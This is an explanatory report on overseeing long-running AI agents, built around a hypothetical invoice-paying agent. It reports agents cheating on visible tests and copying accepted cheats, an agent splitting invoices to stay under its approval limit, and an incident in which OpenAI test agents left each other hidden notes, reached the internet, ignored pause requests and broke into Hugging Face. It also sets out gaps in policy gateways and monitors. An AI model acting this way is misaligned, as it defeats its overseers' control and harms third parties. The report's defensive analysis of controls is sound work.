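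The cheating started without an attacker. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among team agents who saw neither that statement nor any earlier work, 4 of 68 cheated. Cheating then spread through the file where team members could see each other's code. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The exception among the commercial models was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

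The invoice agent could develop a similar habit. It is allowed to pay up to €5,000 without confirmation, so it might split a €9,000 invoice into two payments under that limit. If both go through and the record marks them as successful, the next agent to read it has an example to copy.

Vaid's results are less worrying for memories that contain only notes. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that small. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents counted for the second problem cheated on it.

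The notes experiment doesn't rule out lasting effects in other kinds of memory. The team file contained working code and, in most experiments, a verdict on it. The agents in Dong and colleagues' study stored past work as examples, and that kind of memory is closer to the team file than to a set of notes. Vaid calls the lasting effect of an accepted cheat in shared memory an open problem.

In the meantime, a company could keep bad examples out of what its agents read. When Vaid added a line beside the example saying that an audit had later rejected the accepted cheat, copying only fell from 96% to 68%. Removing the example might work better, but Vaid didn't test this. The company should still keep the rejected work in a log that reviewers can read but agents can't.

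### Erasing a person from an agent's records

Suppose Anna Keller, Brandt's bookkeeper, emails that an invoice will be late because she is ill. The agent saves the note "Keller on sick leave, expect late invoices." Keller later asks the company to erase what it holds about her.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It can keep data that it needs for legal claims or that the law requires it to keep. So the company may have to erase the note about Keller's illness but keep an invoice with her name on it for tax purposes.

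The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This covers both Keller's email and a model's summary of it, and it can cover an embedding that the system can link back to her. The company is usually the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, so it has to deal with her request. A vendor that processes the data on the company's behalf has to help, but the company still needs to know where to look for her data.

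Her illness may by now appear in many places. On Managed Agents, the session log records what the agent reads from memory as well as what it writes. If the agent opened the note in each of 12 monthly payment runs, 12 session logs may contain it. Deleting one copy can leave others behind:

| Copy | How the company removes it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents session log | Delete the session | The memory store and the logs of other sessions |
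| Managed Agents memory | Delete the memory | Earlier versions of it |
| AgentCore raw event | Delete it or let it expire | Long-term memories already extracted from it |
| AgentCore long-term memory | Delete the record | Copies the company has sent to its own data stream |
| Exported files, emails and ledger entries | Delete them in each system | Backups |

According to AWS's *Memory*, customers must set AgentCore's raw events to expire after between 1 and 365 days. But PolicyLayer's *memory_delete_event*, which reproduces a description of an AWS tool, says that deleting an event doesn't affect long-term memories already extracted from it. A company that relied on a 30-day limit could still have the note about Keller a year later.

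AWS says AgentCore's built-in extraction filters personal information out of long-term memories by default, and advises customers to check periodically that this works. Removing names may not be enough, because "Brandt's bookkeeper is on sick leave" still identifies Keller if Brandt has only one bookkeeper. Labels that record a memory's origin can also hold another copy of her name. AWS warns against putting sensitive content in event labels because it doesn't encrypt them with the customer's own key.

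Managed Agents qualify for zero data retention only if they are self-hosted. Every change to a memory creates a version that nobody can edit, and Anthropic keeps each one for at least 30 days unless the customer deletes the whole store. It keeps recent versions of a live memory regardless of age. Older versions "might be deleted after 30 days", so the 30-day period doesn't guarantee when they will be deleted.

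The company can remove Keller's details sooner, without deleting the store, by redacting the old versions. It first has to delete the note or replace it with a clean version, because Anthropic doesn't allow redaction of the current version. Redaction removes the text but keeps the record of who changed what and when. That is a sensible compromise for the memory store, but it doesn't affect the 12 session logs.

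Erasure can also remove the explanation for what an agent did. If the agent held back a reminder to Brandt because of the note about Keller, a redacted history shows that a note existed but not why it mattered. The company can reduce this conflict between erasing personal data and keeping an explanation by identifying people in its logs with internal numbers and storing their names in a separate table. Deleting a person's row from that table then makes many log entries harder to link to them. This works for structured fields, but not for the text of an email in which Keller signs her name and describes her illness.

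The conflict worsens when the company suspects fraud. To find out who planted the false bank details, an investigator needs the original PDF, the session that processed it and the early versions of the note. The GDPR's exception for legal claims can justify keeping that evidence, but not keeping every log indefinitely in case one becomes useful. Microsoft advises people who have clicked on questionable links to consider resetting their assistant's memory. A company whose agent pays invoices should export the memory before resetting it, but Keller's request then has to cover the exported copy too.

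## Where can an agent's actions be checked before they happen?

The bank may not be able to recover money that the invoice agent has sent to the wrong account, so the company needs to catch a bad payment before the payment order is sent, and it has several chances to do so. When the agent pays Brandt, the harness calls a model, the model requests a payment, the agent obtains a credential, and the payment tool contacts the bank. Afterwards, the agent may save a note for next month. The control points differ in who can set them and what those people can check.

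| Control point | Who can set it | What they can check there | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Cloud administrators and the model vendor | Who is calling which model, and with what prompt | Anything the agent does with the answer |
| Spending limit | Cloud administrators | How much the company has spent on model use | Money the agent pays to others |
| Harness | Whoever writes or runs it | The whole prompt and every tool call the model requests | What a program does once it is running in the sandbox |
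| Credential issue | Identity administrators and the owners of the ledger and bank account | Which agent wants access to which system, and for whom | Bad actions within the access granted |
| Tool gateway | Security and compliance staff | The tool, its inputs, the user and earlier calls in the session | Calls that take another route, and false inputs |
| Human approval | The finance department and the application's developers | Whatever the application displays | Facts missing from the screen, and requests approved unread |
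| Network exit | Whoever runs the sandbox | The destination of each connection | Data sent to a permitted destination |
| Memory write | The application's developers | The text and perhaps its source | False text that looks ordinary |

On 1 December 2026 AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, a limited preview in which a company can set a dollar limit on model use for each user, group or role. Once they reach it, AWS stops further requests before they get to a model. AWS logs every change to a limit, and each response shows how much of the budget is left, according to KBY Technologies. The limit applies to what the company pays for model use, not to the payments an agent makes, so the model call that sends €14,200 to a thief might count as only a few cents. The limit is useful against an agent stuck in a loop, but it could also stop a payment run with half the invoices paid.

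Actions need to be checked at both the tool gateway and the network exit, because neither check is enough alone. AWS applies its gateway rules to all tool traffic through the gateway, but a program the agent writes in its sandbox could open its own connection to an outside server and upload the supplier files. Only a control on the sandbox's network would stop that. If the agent is allowed to send email, it could still attach the same files to a message, and the gateway would be the place to catch that.

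### One rule, three payments

A tool call suits automatic checking because it is a structured request with a name, fields and values. AWS's main control, AgentCore Policy, compares each tool call at the gateway with the customer's written rules, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It became generally available in March 2026. The check runs outside the agent's code, so the security team can change a rule without changing the agent. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits (AWS).

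The company might begin with this rule: "The agent may pay a supplier on its own if the payment is €5,000 or less." Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, could express it like this:

```
permit ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"pay_supplier", resource )
when { context.input.amount_cents <= 500000 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. This rule restricts only the tool and the amount. The amount is in whole cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers, the usual way for software to store fractions (AWS's *Limitations*). If the payment tool used euros instead of cents, the same line would set the limit at €500,000, and Cedar would still accept it.

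| Requested payment | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 to Brandt's usual account | Allowed | The amount is within the limit |
| €14,200 to Brandt's usual account | Refused | No rule permits it |
| €4,900 to the account in the forged note about Brandt | Allowed | The rule doesn't mention the account |

Persuasive text in a supplier's PDF can't change the second decision, because the gateway doesn't read the PDF. This is the main advantage of a deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer to the same request. The gateway also lets the third payment through every time.

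### Rules that depend on earlier calls

To stop the third payment, the company has to compare the account number with its supplier register. Cedar considers each request alone, so it can't require that the agent looked up the supplier first. In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent has already done (InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026)). AWS's documentation includes a rule that allows a transfer only to an account the agent has looked up within the past hour (AWS). The same pattern works for Brandt:

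```
permit ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"pay_supplier", resource )
when { context.input.amount_cents <= 500000 }
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"get_supplier"::response{
        input.supplier: context.input.supplier,
        output.account: context.input.account
    }
};
```

The gateway now blocks the €4,900 payment unless the register itself returned that account for Brandt in the past hour. The agent can still split a €9,000 invoice into two payments of €4,500, because each payment meets both conditions.

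A running total per invoice would catch the split, but such totals are easy to get wrong. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. If one word of the rule is changed so that it adds up requests instead, the third request brings the total to $6,000 and the gateway refuses it.

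Counting requests also has a drawback, because refused attempts count toward the cap. If the daily cap is €20,000 and an agent twice tries and fails to pay €14,200, the gateway counts €28,400 and refuses even a €50 payment until the earlier attempts are a day old. Blocking legitimate payments is safer than allowing excess ones, but suppliers will be paid late and somebody will have to work out why.

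AWS also limits how much history a rule can use. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the longest window is 24 hours, and the history covers a single policy session, a series of requests with the same session ID, which the company's application supplies. If the agent pays half of the €9,000 on Monday and half on Wednesday, the first payment is outside the window by the time of the second. Each new session also starts from zero, so an agent could pay out €200,000 in a day across ten sessions with a €20,000 cap each. Adding or changing one of these rules ends the open sessions, and their replacements start with an empty history.

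For a task that lasts three days, the payment tool is a better place to check the per-invoice total because it can use the ledger, which shows everything the company has paid on an invoice, regardless of session or date.

### How Greenlight drafts and checks rules

People can write a few such rules by hand, but a large company may have thousands of policies, many of them in manuals written for people. AWS Greenlight, which AWS previewed on 1 December 2026, is meant to turn these policies into rules and look for mistakes before the rules take effect. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process.

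Greenlight denies the agent every tool and network destination by default, and the team chooses which connections to allow. A language model drafts rules from material the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. AWS then applies automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish what follows from a set of rules and assumptions. The team can see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. Once the team approves the rules, Greenlight deploys them to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, AWS's open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the rules outside the harness, where the agent can't change them.

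Automated reasoning can cover cases that ordinary testing leaves unchecked. A tester might try payments of €3,000 and €14,200 and find that both give the right result. A solver, the program that does the reasoning, treats the amount as an unknown and searches for any value that would break the rule. If it proves that there is none, the result holds for every amount. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, describes AWS as claiming that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in all of them. That gets the method backwards, because the policy can be trusted in every scenario only if the solver has covered them all.

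The search can also cover combinations of permissions. Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to update the supplier register, because suppliers sometimes move office. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but together they let the agent get around the account rule, because it could save the forged account in the register, look it up, and then pay into it. A clerk reviewing the rules one at a time could easily miss this. According to Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research quoted in the Chinese trade report *AWS推出Greenlight* (CBINEWS, 2026), Greenlight goes through every order in which an agent could call its tools and looks for permissions that become dangerous in combination.

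If it does this well, Greenlight fills a gap that AWS had acknowledged in Dogwood. When AWS released Dogwood, Cedar's automated reasoning tools couldn't analyse conditions about earlier calls, and InfoQ reports that this was why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. AgentCore Policy and an open-source toolkit that Microsoft released in April already enforced rules outside the agent, as Dickson points out.

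Replaying past calls is good at finding rules that are too strict. If a draft rule would have blocked 40 genuine payments last quarter, the team can fix it before it affects any supplier. Replay is much weaker at finding rules that are too loose, because the records may contain no fraud for the rule to miss. AgentCore also has a mode that logs what a rule would decide without enforcing it, which has the same weakness.

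Basing rules on past behaviour is risky. Greenlight drafts rules partly from what agents have done before, and after deployment it proposes updates from recent activity. If the invoice agent has been splitting large invoices and nobody objected, splitting will look like normal practice in the records, and the model could propose a rule that allows it. The team has to approve each proposal, but to judge this one it needs to know why the agent was splitting invoices.

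### What a proof covers

Preethi C N, who directs AgentCore at AWS, said Greenlight offers "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement" (Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). AWS's Matt Garman said Greenlight's logic proves that an agent cannot break a specified rule (Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*).

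This is close to right for the enforcement step. A correct gateway will reject a payment of €5,000.01 every time, whatever the model was told. But the claim applies only to the rule as specified, and much of the difficulty is in specifying it.

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a bank whose agent may issue refunds of up to $2,500. Any refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that charge within the previous 30 minutes. The generated rule checks that the approval and the refund have the same charge ID, but it doesn't compare amounts, and the approval request doesn't include one. A supervisor who means to approve a $600 refund would also be approving a $2,400 refund on the same charge, unless the refund tool checks the amount itself. A solver could prove that no refund above $500 happens without an approval, and the bank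 could still pay out $1,800 more than the supervisor intended.

AWS acknowledges in the same guide that its software can check whether a generated rule is well formed and refers to tools and fields that exist, but only the owner of the original document can judge whether the rule means what the document's author meant. AWS returns each rule beside the sentence it came from so that the two are easier to compare. This helps most with translation errors, and less when the original sentence left something out, as the bank's did.

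The proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the rules. Drawing on AWS's documentation, Dickson lists several in CBINEWS's report:

- Greenlight assumes that tools report truthfully, so an identity check that wrongly returns "verified" is outside the proof.
- It doesn't know who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that fact.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another.
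- The permission check covers the runtime and gateway that the team names, and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a different gateway.

Some questions also go unanswered. Dickson points out that mathematics can prove that the rulebook is consistent with itself, but not that it is the right one.

AWS has used automated reasoning for more than a decade on questions such as whether a storage folder is open to the internet. Its success there is only partly reassuring, because AWS's own systems hold all the permissions that decide such a question. The solver has no record of whether Brandt has really changed banks.

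A gateway can't enforce some requirements, because it can only allow or refuse a call. Faye (2026), in *AWS executives*, reports an example from Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, about an airline that rebooks 100,000 passengers a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 of them. Greenlight recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded and, by this account, proved that it holds. A gateway couldn't enforce that rule, because refusing calls doesn't find anyone a seat. It could enforce a narrower rule, such as never cancelling a booking before the passenger has a confirmed replacement. That would prevent one way of stranding people, but a passenger whose flight was cancelled because of weather would still need a seat. Rules about what must eventually happen are on Dogwood's list of future features, according to InfoQ.

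The invoice company's rules can limit its losses. A completely compromised agent can't steal more than €20,000 a day if three conditions hold: every payment passes through the gateway, the requests in a session can't total more than €20,000 in any 24 hours, and the application makes all its payments in a single session. The company has to check these conditions, but it doesn't have to trust the model. The third condition fails whenever a rule change forces a new session.

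### The 35% success rate

Garman's case for Greenlight rests on a calculation. He said in his keynote that an agent with a 0.1% error rate would get through 1,000 loops successfully only about 35% of the time, as Mzekandaba reports. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999, the chance that all 1,000 succeed is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 36.8%

so his figure is slightly low. The invoice agent's 200 steps would give 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

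The formula assumes that errors are independent, that any single error ruins the task, and that nobody corrects one. Agents often break the last assumption, since a failed search or a program that crashes usually produces an error message and the agent tries again. If the agent or a check catches and repairs a fraction c of the errors, the success rate becomes (1 − 0.001(1 − c))¹⁰⁰⁰:

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Tasks that succeed |
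|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| 50% | 60.6% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.0% |

The share of tasks that contain an error also depends on whether errors are independent. If each misunderstanding spoils ten steps, the same average error rate leaves about 90% of tasks without any error, and the rest have ten errors each.

The calculation is a good argument for catching errors, but a weaker one for Greenlight in particular. A gateway catches only errors that break a rule. It would miss an agent paying the wrong one of two genuine invoices if the amount and account were correct. When the gateway does refuse a bad call, the agent still has to find the right action. And if a rule wrongly refuses 0.1% of good calls and each refusal halts the work, only 36.8% of 1,000-step tasks will finish without an interruption.

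### Checks that judge intent

A rule can't express "don't pay an invoice while we are arguing about the delivery" unless some field records the argument. AWS's guide to writing rules says a similar requirement, to act in the customer's best financial interest, belongs in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations. A second model can come closer to applying the invoice instruction, because it can read the email about the delivery, compare it with the proposed payment and advise against paying.

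Companies can combine the two kinds of check. Another of AWS's sample rules blocks a dispute from being filed if a separate AWS service, Bedrock Guardrails, finds a US Social Security number in the description with a confidence score of at least 0.2. Blocking at that threshold is deterministic, but the score is an estimate, so a customer who sees "policy enforced" in a log should know that only the blocking was certain.

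Anthropic has published error rates for a model that checks the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent (*Claude Code auto mode*, 2026). The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If a checker caught 83% of errors in Garman's example and the agent repaired them all, the success rate would rise from 37% to 84%, with about four needless interruptions per 1,000 steps. That is a large improvement for routine work, but it is less reassuring for payments, because an attacker can keep rewording an invoice until the checker lets it through.

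### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A different approach is to stop the text in an invoice from influencing which actions the agent takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL that does this with two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads untrusted material, such as an email, and extracts the values the program needs, but can't call any tools.

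For the invoice agent, the first model's program might extract the amount from Brandt's PDF, look up Brandt's account in the register, and pay. A sentence hidden in the PDF can't add a step, because the model that chose the steps never reads the PDF. The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from, so the company can require that account numbers come from the register. The software will then block a payment to an account number that came from a PDF.

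AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection using simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of these tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. That tradeoff seems reasonable for an agent that moves money.

The guarantee covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what it reads. A forged PDF can still contain a false amount, and the vendor's hidden recommendation on page 47 of a bid could still distort a summary. The design also works better for jobs whose steps are predictable. A model can plan how to pay a stack of invoices without reading them, because the steps are much the same each time. Answering a supplier's complaint is harder to plan in advance because the right next step depends on what the supplier wrote. The invoice agent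 does both jobs over three days, and the company might reasonably use CaMeL's design only for the payments.

### When a person has to approve

AWS presents Greenlight partly as a way to rely less on human approval. Wheatley describes the complaint that agents spend their time waiting for people, which defeats the purpose of automating the work. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Info-Tech quoted by CBINEWS, adds that people who approve every action eventually miss things.

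The available figures are consistent with that, though they come from programmers using Claude Code. Anthropic reported in its account of auto mode that users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. This doesn't show how many people approved without reading, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have stopped reading individual requests because they preferred to watch the work and step in.

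To measure how often the finance manager approves requests she should reject, the company could add a few false ones to her queue each month, such as a payment to a known supplier with a changed account number. The payment tool would have to block these payments even if she approved them.

The €5,000 limit probably helps too, because it sends her fewer requests. But suppliers who guess the limit may submit invoices for €4,900, so the company can also send her a random sample of smaller payments. Any payment to a new account should go to her regardless of size, because she, unlike the gateway, can make the phone call that would expose a forged change of bank details.

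Rules can require an approval, but they can't check how carefully anyone reviewed the request. In Dogwood, an approval is an earlier tool call that returned "approved". If the application approves every request automatically, the gateway will accept the result as if a manager had read the request.

Her decision also depends on what the application shows her. For the €14,200 payment, it should show the invoice, the account number, whether that number has changed since the last payment, and recent emails that mention the invoice. The application should fetch these emails directly from the mailbox. If it displays the agent's summary instead, she will see "checked and ready to pay" but not the dispute that compaction removed from the agent's prompt.

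## How is a long-running agent watched, stopped and its work undone?

On Wednesday the finance manager approved the €14,200 payment to Brandt, and the bank carried it out. On Thursday she learns that the company is still disputing the delivery. She wants to know how this happened, keep the agent from making another bad payment, and get the money back. How much she can find out depends on what the runtime and the systems around it recorded.

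### The trace of one payment

A trace is a time-ordered record of an agent's work. This one follows the Brandt payment:

| Time | Event | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:12 | The manager tells the agent to pay Brandt only after she has spoken to the supplier | Session log |
| Tue 15:40 | The harness replaces the history with a summary | Session log |
| Tue 21:05 | The agent asks to pay €14,200 to the account ending 0417 | Session log |
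| Wed 09:02 | The finance application answers "allow" | Session log |
| Wed 09:02 | The agent gets a one-hour token to act for the manager | Identity service |
| Wed 09:03 | The gateway lets the payment call through | Gateway log |
| Wed 09:03 | The bank accepts the order and returns a reference number | Session log and bank |
| Wed 09:04 | The agent saves the note "Brandt invoice paid" | Memory store |

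An investigator can already tell that the agent received the instruction to wait. It made its request after compaction, so an obvious possibility is that the summary didn't preserve the instruction. The approval came from the finance application, whose login records should show whether the manager was signed in. Comparing the account number with the supplier register would show whether the money went to Brandt or a thief.

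The trace doesn't show whether Monday's instruction was still in the prompt on Tuesday night, and the session log may not contain the prompt as the model received it. Storing every prompt would take little space. Without compaction, the agent's 200 calls carry 20.1 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes at roughly four characters per token. But every stored prompt is another copy of suppliers' emails, which the company has to protect and may have to erase.

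Runtime logs also tend to leave out what happens inside a program. If the agent runs a script in its sandbox, the session log records the command and its output, but not necessarily which files the script read or which connections it opened. To see those, the company needs separate logs from the sandbox and its network. The session log often leaves out the model's reasoning too, as on Managed Agents.

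Someone also has to match records from different systems, which is much easier if every record includes the session ID and not just the agent's name.

### Who can read the records

Suppose OpenAI runs the harness and the company runs the sandbox in its own AWS account. Each of the three can then read different records:

| Record | The company | AWS | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Can fetch them from the session | Doesn't need them to run the sandbox | Keeps them with the session |
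| The model's full reasoning | Usually can't read it | Can't read it | Can read it |
| Activity in the sandbox | Can read whatever it chose to log | Runs the machines and may store the logs | Sees its own commands and their results |
| Ledger and bank records | Can read them | No access, unless it hosts the systems | Sees only what the tools return |

The company can read most of this, but not the agent's reasoning, which might show why it asked to pay. If the company used OpenAI's models through Bedrock instead, AWS would handle the prompts and OpenAI might see none of them. Whether a provider can open a record it stores depends on the contract and on who holds the encryption keys.

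### The break-in at Hugging Face

Records don't help much if nobody acts on them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, after OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up on them. They left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and used that service to reach the internet and search for solutions. They expected to find some at Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

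The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The two reports also show how many chances OpenAI had to intervene:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the notes |
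| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and responders found an unauthorised user on it | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumed, and within a day agents were leaving notes and reaching the internet again | Didn't detect this until after the break-in |
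| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unknown AI agents | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping ExploitGym runs and investigating |

The alert on 27 June and the investigation that followed both worked. The responders discovered that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The response failed in the decision to let the run continue, and then in the handover, because eight days later the leaders cleaning up the same service didn't know the message board existed. Many of the agents had also used the same credential for the package service, which would have made it hard to tell them apart in its logs.

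Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days such work would usually take. It could reconstruct what the intruder had done but could not identify whose model was behind the attack.

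On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

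The incident happened in an internal test that OpenAI ran with many of its usual safeguards switched off. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a commercial invoice agent would break into another company, but better evidence of how an organisation can see warnings and still fail to stop its agents, because that failure didn't depend on the missing safeguards.

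OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but hadn't used it on these tests. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved them knowing about the break-in, so they may do less well on a different kind of failure. METR reported in October that it and Redwood Research had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as of July. OpenAI says it has since extended the monitoring.

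### Monitoring and privacy

A vendor has good reason to watch what customers' agents do, since somebody could use an agent to attack other companies. But the invoice company has equally good reason to keep its suppliers' emails and bank details in its own cloud account, where the vendor can't read them.

Automatic filters can ease this conflict, because they can check each request as it arrives without anyone storing it. That may be enough to catch an open request to break into a bank, but it is less useful against a plan whose steps each look harmless. The notes OpenAI's agents left each other became alarming when someone could compare many runs over several weeks, and a vendor that keeps no history can't make that comparison.

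The monitor could also run inside the customer's account and send the vendor only its alerts. This would suit the invoice company, which wants to know if its agent misbehaves. It would be much weaker against a customer who deliberately misuses the agent, because that customer could control the machine that reports misuse. Vendors might reasonably offer this to customers they have checked, or for agents with narrow permissions, but it can't replace their own monitoring in every case.

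Vendors' filters can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face began its investigation, it sent the attack logs to commercial AI models, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish the victim from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it, though it says this isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

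### Stopping everything that is running

The finance manager may think of the invoice agent as one thing with one off switch. In fact she has to stop several things, and each step leaves something that could still be running:

| Step | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the loop | The main agent's next model call | Programs already running in the sandbox, and subagents with loops of their own |
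| End the subagents | The work the main agent gave them | Anything they started elsewhere |
| Cancel scheduled runs | Later sessions | The current session |
| Revoke credentials | New logins to the ledger, mailbox and bank | Tokens already issued, until they expire, and orders the bank has accepted |
| Close the sandbox's network | Uploads and other connections from the sandbox | Tool calls that the harness makes from outside it |
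| Shut down the sandbox | Programs running there | The harness, which may start a new sandbox |

Messaging the agent to stop is weaker than any of these steps, because the message only adds text to the prompt. During the Hugging Face incident, one of OpenAI's agents wrote on the message board that others had "ignored our pause requests".

The manager should block new payments first, since they are the hardest to reverse. If every payment goes through the gateway, a single rule there can block them all. She can then cancel the scheduled runs and pause the agent and its subagents. She can leave the sandbox running until someone has copied its files, because some services delete them when the machine shuts down. When OpenAI took its package service offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage for the same reason.

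An abrupt stop, like a crash, can leave a payment in the log with no record of whether it went through. The company should therefore let payments in progress finish where it safely can, and check the rest with the bank before anyone restarts the agent.

OpenAI's clean-up on 5 July was incomplete. It removed the exposed credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. When OpenAI resumed testing, agents found other ways to do the same things. The research model had been in training while the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The model may therefore have learned a habit that erasing the board couldn't remove.

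The second attempt went much further. OpenAI says that in the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had made. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and, at first, cut off all outgoing network access from the research sandboxes. By 23 July, staff reported that every workload using that family of models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it.

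On 29 July, ten days after the alert and six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running with little traffic and shut it down. To be sure its agent has stopped, a company needs a list of everything the agent can start, and someone has to check that each item is no longer running.

Revoking credentials can also be difficult. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a copy of a signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to become administrators again. Deleting the old accounts wouldn't have prevented this, because the key could create new credentials. After such a theft, a company has to replace the key. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues for familiar remedies: giving each program as few permissions as possible, using short-lived credentials,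 and watching for accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human".

Someone also needs the authority to stop a run, and OpenAI now has clearer rules on who can do that and who can approve a restart. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore run for about an hour after being flagged before anyone has to stop it.

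Responding within an hour would probably have been soon enough in July, when the break-in took several days. An hour is too long for an agent that pays invoices, because at one payment a minute it would make 60 payments. The invoice company would do better to pause payments automatically when a serious alert arrives and have a person decide whether to restart them. A false alarm would then only delay payments. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems and ending tests when staff don't respond to an alert.

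### Undoing what the agent did

Once the agent has stopped, the company can undo some of its changes by restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. For example, restoring Tuesday's checkpoint would recover a spreadsheet the agent damaged on Wednesday. If the memory store keeps earlier versions, the company can also recover a note the agent overwrote.

But restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse anything that happened outside the runtime. If the company restores both the files and the memory to Tuesday, Brandt still has the money, but the agent has lost its note that it paid, so it may try to pay the invoice again. The company therefore has to compare the restored state with the bank's records and the ledger before it lets the agent continue.

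Payments and emails need a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the effect of the first. How well this works varies:

| What the agent did | What the company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Made a wrong ledger entry | Post an entry that reverses it | Both entries, which auditors will want to see |
| Paid Brandt too early | Ask for the money back or deduct it from a later invoice | The dispute, and Brandt may refuse |
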